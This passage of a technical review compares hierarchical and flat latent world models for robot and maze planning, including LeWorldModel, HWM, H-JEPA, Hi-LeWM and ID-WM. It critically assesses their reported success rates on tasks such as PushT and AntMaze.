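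The tasks also require almost no memory. Most of the images show everything the agent needs to know, and the planner in *H-JEPA* starts each plan from the current frame alone. The experiments can therefore test whether levels help with prediction and search, but not whether they help an agent tell apart rooms that look identical.

### LeWorldModel, a flat baseline

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced the flat model that two of these studies build on. An encoder turns each image into a vector z of 192 numbers, and a transformer predicts the next vector from recent vectors and actions. The training loss has two terms:

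L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

The first is the squared prediction error. The second guards against collapse by projecting a batch of vectors Z onto 1,024 random directions and measuring how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve. If all the vectors were identical, the penalty would be large.

The model has only 15 million parameters, and planning with the cross-entropy method takes less than a second. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that it can plan only over short horizons and suggest hierarchical models as a remedy.

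### Two time scales in one latent space

In April 2026, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* introduced HWM, which adds a second, slower predictor to a flat world model. Both predictors use the same latent space. To train the slow one, the researchers pick waypoints along a recording, and an encoder compresses all the actions between two waypoints into a short vector called a macro-action. The slow predictor learns to jump from one waypoint to the next, given the macro-action. HWM then plans as follows:

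1. The upper planner searches for a few macro-actions that should lead to the goal.
2. The first state it predicts along the way becomes the subgoal.
3. The lower planner searches for ordinary actions that reach the subgoal.
4. The agent carries out the first of these actions, takes a new image and plans again.

In one test, a real robot arm had to pick up a cup or a box and put it somewhere else. The flat planner, which used the same low-level model as HWM, failed in all 50 trials with each object. HWM succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box. The 50 trials with each object covered only ten arrangements, and repeated trials of the same arrangement nearly always had the same outcome, so the effective sample is much smaller than 50. Still, HWM succeeded at least once in eight of the ten cup arrangements.

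Reaching for the object can take the arm further from its goal position, which misleads a flat planner. When the researchers gave the flat planner an extra image of the arm grasping the object, it succeeded in 80% of trials with either object. They conclude that the world model was good enough and the flat planner's search was at fault. But the extra image also halved the task, so the test shows only that the model's short predictions were good enough, not that it could have predicted the whole task.

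The researchers also tested HWM in simulation. On PushT, the flat model was DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a frozen vision network. In the maze task, the agent sees the maze from above and has to navigate layouts that weren't in its training data.

| Task | Distance to the goal | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| PushT | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| PushT | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
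| Maze | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

The gap between the hierarchical and flat planners widens with distance, as expected if flatness is the problem. HWM also matched or beat the flat planner with as little as a third of the planning time. The size of the gain in the hardest mazes is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 63% for a flat model of about the same size. Making the flat models larger didn't help in either task.

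Two further tests help explain why the second time scale works. The first measured prediction error on robot videos. To predict two seconds ahead, the fast model needs up to 16 steps and the slow model only one. The fast model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the slow model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. This supports the claim that a flat model loses accuracy because it takes many small steps.

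In the second test, the upper planner searched over full lists of ordinary actions instead of macro-actions. The success rate in the hardest mazes fell from 83% to 37%, below the flat planner's. A longer time step is therefore not enough if the upper planner still has to choose every small movement.

### A separate latent space for each level

In HWM, a subgoal contains as much detail as any other latent state. A walking robot's subgoal includes the pose of every leg, even if only the robot's location matters. *H-JEPA*, published in October 2026, gives each level its own latent space as well as its own time scale.

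The lowest level is a LeWorldModel. Each higher level takes every other latent state from the level below, passes it through a further encoder and learns to predict the next one in this new space. A prediction covers 5 environment steps at the lowest level, then 10, 20 and 40 at the levels above. Each encoder learns together with its predictor, so training pushes each level to drop details that it can't predict over its own time step. During planning, the agent re-encodes the lower level's predictions in the upper level's space before comparing them with the subgoal, so the lower planner doesn't have to match details that the upper level has dropped.

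The method was tested in four simulated environments: Visual AntMaze, FourRoom, Cube and PushT. In Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. In FourRoom, a dot moves between rooms whose doors may be closed, while a second dot wanders about and sometimes jumps to a random place. In Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube. The table gives average success rates over three training runs, each tested on the same 50 tasks.

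| Environment | Flat | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| FourRoom | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| PushT | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

The rise from 18% to 73% on AntMaze is far larger than the differences between training runs. The drop from three levels to four is not, so it may be due to chance. There is also little to plan at a fourth level in this maze, because the average route of about 82 steps is only two steps at that level.

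On Cube, the task is so short that the system never uses the third level's planner. The gain from 47% to 60% must therefore come from differences in training, other settings or chance.

### Longer time steps or more abstract states

H-JEPA differs from a flat planner in both its time scales and its latent spaces. The cleanest comparison in this group of studies separates the two by testing H-JEPA against a version of HWM built with the same code, data and training settings, but with one latent space shared by all levels.

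HWM had a higher average success rate than the flat planner in all four environments, so longer time steps helped even without more abstract states. Separate latent spaces made the biggest difference on AntMaze, where three-level H-JEPA succeeded almost twice as often as three-level HWM. They helped somewhat on Cube but made little difference on FourRoom and PushT.

More abstract states can help by providing better subgoals and a better measure of distance to the goal. In the lowest latent space of the AntMaze model, the distance to a goal hardly varies except very close to it, so it gives the search little guidance. At the higher levels, the distance rises gradually along the corridors. One experiment tested whether this better distance measure was enough by searching only at the lowest level and scoring each plan by its distance to the goal in a higher level's space.

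On AntMaze, this one-level search succeeded in 21–31% of tasks, depending on the model and on which level supplied the distance. The three-level model reached at most 22% with this search, compared with 73% with the full planner. The better distance measure therefore explains little of the gain on AntMaze, most of which depends on planning with subgoals. On FourRoom, the better distance measure alone raised the three-level model's success rate from 43% to 71%, and the full planner reached 96%. The distance measure alone brought no clear benefit on Cube or PushT.

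Subgoals also give the lower planner a more reliable measure of progress. Distances along expert routes were scored on how steadily they fell, with 1 meaning that the distance fell at every step. The distance to the final goal scored 0.48–0.75, while the distance to the next subgoal scored 0.89–1.00. A planner that follows subgoals is therefore less likely to reach a stretch where the right move increases the measured distance.

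### When higher levels become more abstract

The higher levels became more abstract in only some environments. On AntMaze, they lost most of the information about the robot's legs but kept its location. On FourRoom, they lost information about the second dot, which jumps unpredictably, but kept information about the agent. On PushT and Cube, the second level kept nearly everything.

The researchers attribute this to differences in how quickly parts of the scene change. In AntMaze, FourRoom and a third environment with a simulated humanoid, the fastest part changed 3.1 to 12.7 times as quickly as the slowest. In PushT, Cube and DROID, a collection of real robot videos, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and there was little abstraction. The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because there are only six environments and they also differ in many other ways. Varying the speed of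 the second dot in FourRoom would be a more direct test.

The robot looking for the white tile is a favourable case by this measure, because its camera view changes with every turn, the room it is in changes much less often, and the tile doesn't move. But a preference for slow features can also make a model represent the wrong things. In the DROID robot videos, the background stays the same throughout each recording but differs between recordings. Models trained on these videos learned to represent the background but not the moving arm, until a loss was added that required them to recover the action from two successive states. With this loss, adding a second planning level brought the planned movements closer to a human operator's, but no robot carried them out.

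### Why more levels failed on PushT

With three levels, success on PushT fell from 40% to 17%, and with four it fell almost to zero. The researchers blame a shortage of training data. Models with more levels need longer training clips, and each clip has to fit within one recording. A four-level model needs clips of at least 121 steps, and the average PushT recording has 125. As a result, a three-level model gets 58% as many clips per round of training as a one-level model, and a four-level model gets 14% as many.

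Results from the four-level model support this explanation. When the researchers used its lowest level alone, as a flat planner, it succeeded in only 1.3% of tasks, so the whole model had trained badly, not just its upper levels. The explanation is less convincing for the three-level model. Its lowest level alone succeeded in 31% of tasks, but adding the upper levels reduced this to 17%. Training every model on the same number of clips would show how much the data shortage matters.

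Whether a second level helps also depends on the training data. In another set of AntMaze experiments, the researchers trained two-level models on aimless exploration, on short purposeful walks, or on both. With exploration data alone, adding the second level reduced the success rate from 18% to 11%. The best model, which learned its lower level from exploration and its upper level from purposeful walks, succeeded in 67% of tasks. Swapping the two kinds of data reduced success to 2%. The lower level apparently needs data covering many different movements, while the upper level needs recordings of the robot walking purposefully.

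### An added level that made planning worse

Caselli and colleagues built Hi-LeWM by adding a level to an already trained LeWorldModel. They froze the original model and trained only a slower predictor and an encoder for macro-actions, as in HWM. On PushT, Hi-LeWM did worse than the flat planner at all three distances.

| Distance to the goal | Flat | Hi-LeWM | Hi-LeWM, restricted search | Hi-LeWM, restricted search and fixed subgoals |
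|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 94.0% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| 50 steps | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| 75 steps | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% | 22.0% |

To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the upper planner's subgoals with real future states from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%. The lower planner could therefore follow good subgoals, but the upper planner didn't produce them.

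They then looked at plans with two jumps. When the upper model received macro-actions from a real recording, its error was 0.081 after the first jump and 0.216 after the second, as expected if errors compound. When the search chose the macro-actions, the first predicted state was much further from the real one (0.347), but the second almost exactly matched the goal (0.011). The search had found macro-actions that seemed to reach the goal, but through a state that was useless as a subgoal. Schiewer and colleagues found a similar problem in their hierarchical version of Dreamer, so it is not specific to JEPAs.

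The restricted search starts from macro-actions that occurred in the training data and changes them only slightly. With this search, the hierarchical planner outperformed the flat one at 75 steps. At 50 steps it did so only if the agent also kept its original list of subgoals instead of replanning them. These gains of 14.7 and 11.3 percentage points may be somewhat inflated because Caselli and colleagues report each planner's best setting, and they tried eight settings for each type of Hi-LeWM search but only three for the flat planner at these distances. Hi-LeWM also evaluated more candidate plans. The unrestricted version did worse than the flat planner despite these advantages.

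HWM may have avoided the problem because it searches only within the range of macro-actions seen in training. Its macro-actions are also smaller, with four numbers for the robot arm and eight for the mazes, compared with 32 in Hi-LeWM. Caselli and colleagues add that HWM used a much larger model on PushT, and they warn against treating their own result as a general limit of hierarchy.

### Choosing only reachable subgoals

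*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) also found that the hard part is finding a route between distant states. Its first method drew a straight line in latent space from the start to the goal and inferred the actions between neighbouring points. The method recovered the actions between real neighbouring states almost perfectly but planned poorly, which suggests that points on the line were often not valid intermediate states. *FF-JEPA* (2026) takes its subgoals from a model trained on a few expert demonstrations, which don't need to include actions.

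*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes the upper planner's search space to the input noise of a diffusion model. This model, the upper level of a system called ID-WM, turns random noise into a state that the agent could reach within 25 environment steps. Each noise vector leads to a different reachable state, so the planner can choose subgoals by choosing noise. A penalty on extreme values discourages noise unlike any in training. The lower level then searches for the actions, as in HWM.

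Zhou and colleagues report a 135% improvement over a flat planner, from 41% to 96% average success across six navigation and pushing tasks. The models in these tasks received exact positions instead of images. Most of the improvement came from four versions of PushT, since the flat planner already succeeded in 97% of trials in the maze and 88% in a two-room task.

On PushT with images, the hierarchy had a smaller advantage, but it still did better at longer distances. ID-WM used DINO-WM as its lower level, so comparing it with flat DINO-WM shows what the upper level adds.

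| Goal | Flat DINO-WM | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps away | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps away | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps away | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random | 0% | 2% | 26% |

ID-WM's advantage doesn't come only from more computation. It takes about three times as long as the flat planner to reach a goal, so Zhou and colleagues let the flat planner replan three times as often. On PushT with exact positions and random goals, the flat planner's success rate rose only from 21% to 28%, compared with 77% for ID-WM. They conclude that the flat planner fails because of compounding prediction errors rather than too little search. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the planner repeated the same kind of search with the same measure of distance. Replacing the model with the true dynamics, as Gao and colleagues did for LeWorldModel, would separate the effect of prediction errors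 from that of the search and distance measure.

Another experiment varied the length of the jumps. The upper planner succeeded in 6% of trials when it covered a given stretch of time in 25 short jumps, and in 96% when it covered the same stretch in five longer ones. The short jumps were no longer than the lower level's steps, so the upper planner had to predict as many steps as a flat planner would. With jumps twice that length, success reached 64% at the best setting.

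### One task in four studies

Four of these studies tested PushT from images with the goal 75 steps away, and their results differ widely.

| Study | Flat planner | Planner with more levels |
|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | 17% (DINO-WM) | 61% (HWM) |
| *H-JEPA* | 40% (LeWorldModel) | 45% (two levels), 17% (three) |
| Caselli and colleagues | 18% (LeWorldModel) | 15% (free search), 33% (restricted) |
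| Zhou and colleagues | 0% (DINO-WM) | 14% (HWM), 50% (ID-WM) |

LeWorldModel succeeded in 40% of trials in one study and 18% in another. This 22-point gap is larger than the benefit of a second planning level in either study. The studies allowed different numbers of steps, and one planner improved its actions by following gradients while the other used random sampling. The code for this version of HWM was not public, so Zhou and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, and its success rate fell from 61% to 14%. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies, but even these depend on how carefully the researchers tuned the flat planner.

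### Flat planners with a value function

For Dreamer, the most important missing comparison is with a flat planner that has a learned value function. Such planners succeeded almost every time in the simpler TwoRoom task. A value function could do some of what subgoals do here, since it can give a high score to a move that leads away from the goal image but towards success.

The closest evidence comes from agents that learn a policy and a value function from recordings, without a world model. One of them, GCIQL, did worse than the flat planner in the HWM study, scoring 7.5% on PushT at 75 steps and 33% in the hardest mazes. But unlike Dreamer, GCIQL could not collect new experience or train on imagined trajectories, and the test mazes were new to it.

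HIQL, an agent with a value function and a two-level policy, found much shorter routes than ID-WM in a maze that its training data covered well. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, HIQL's successful trips took 34 steps on average, compared with 164 for ID-WM, although it succeeded less often (83% against 99%). Zhou and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by replacing ID-WM's latent distance with a learned value function.
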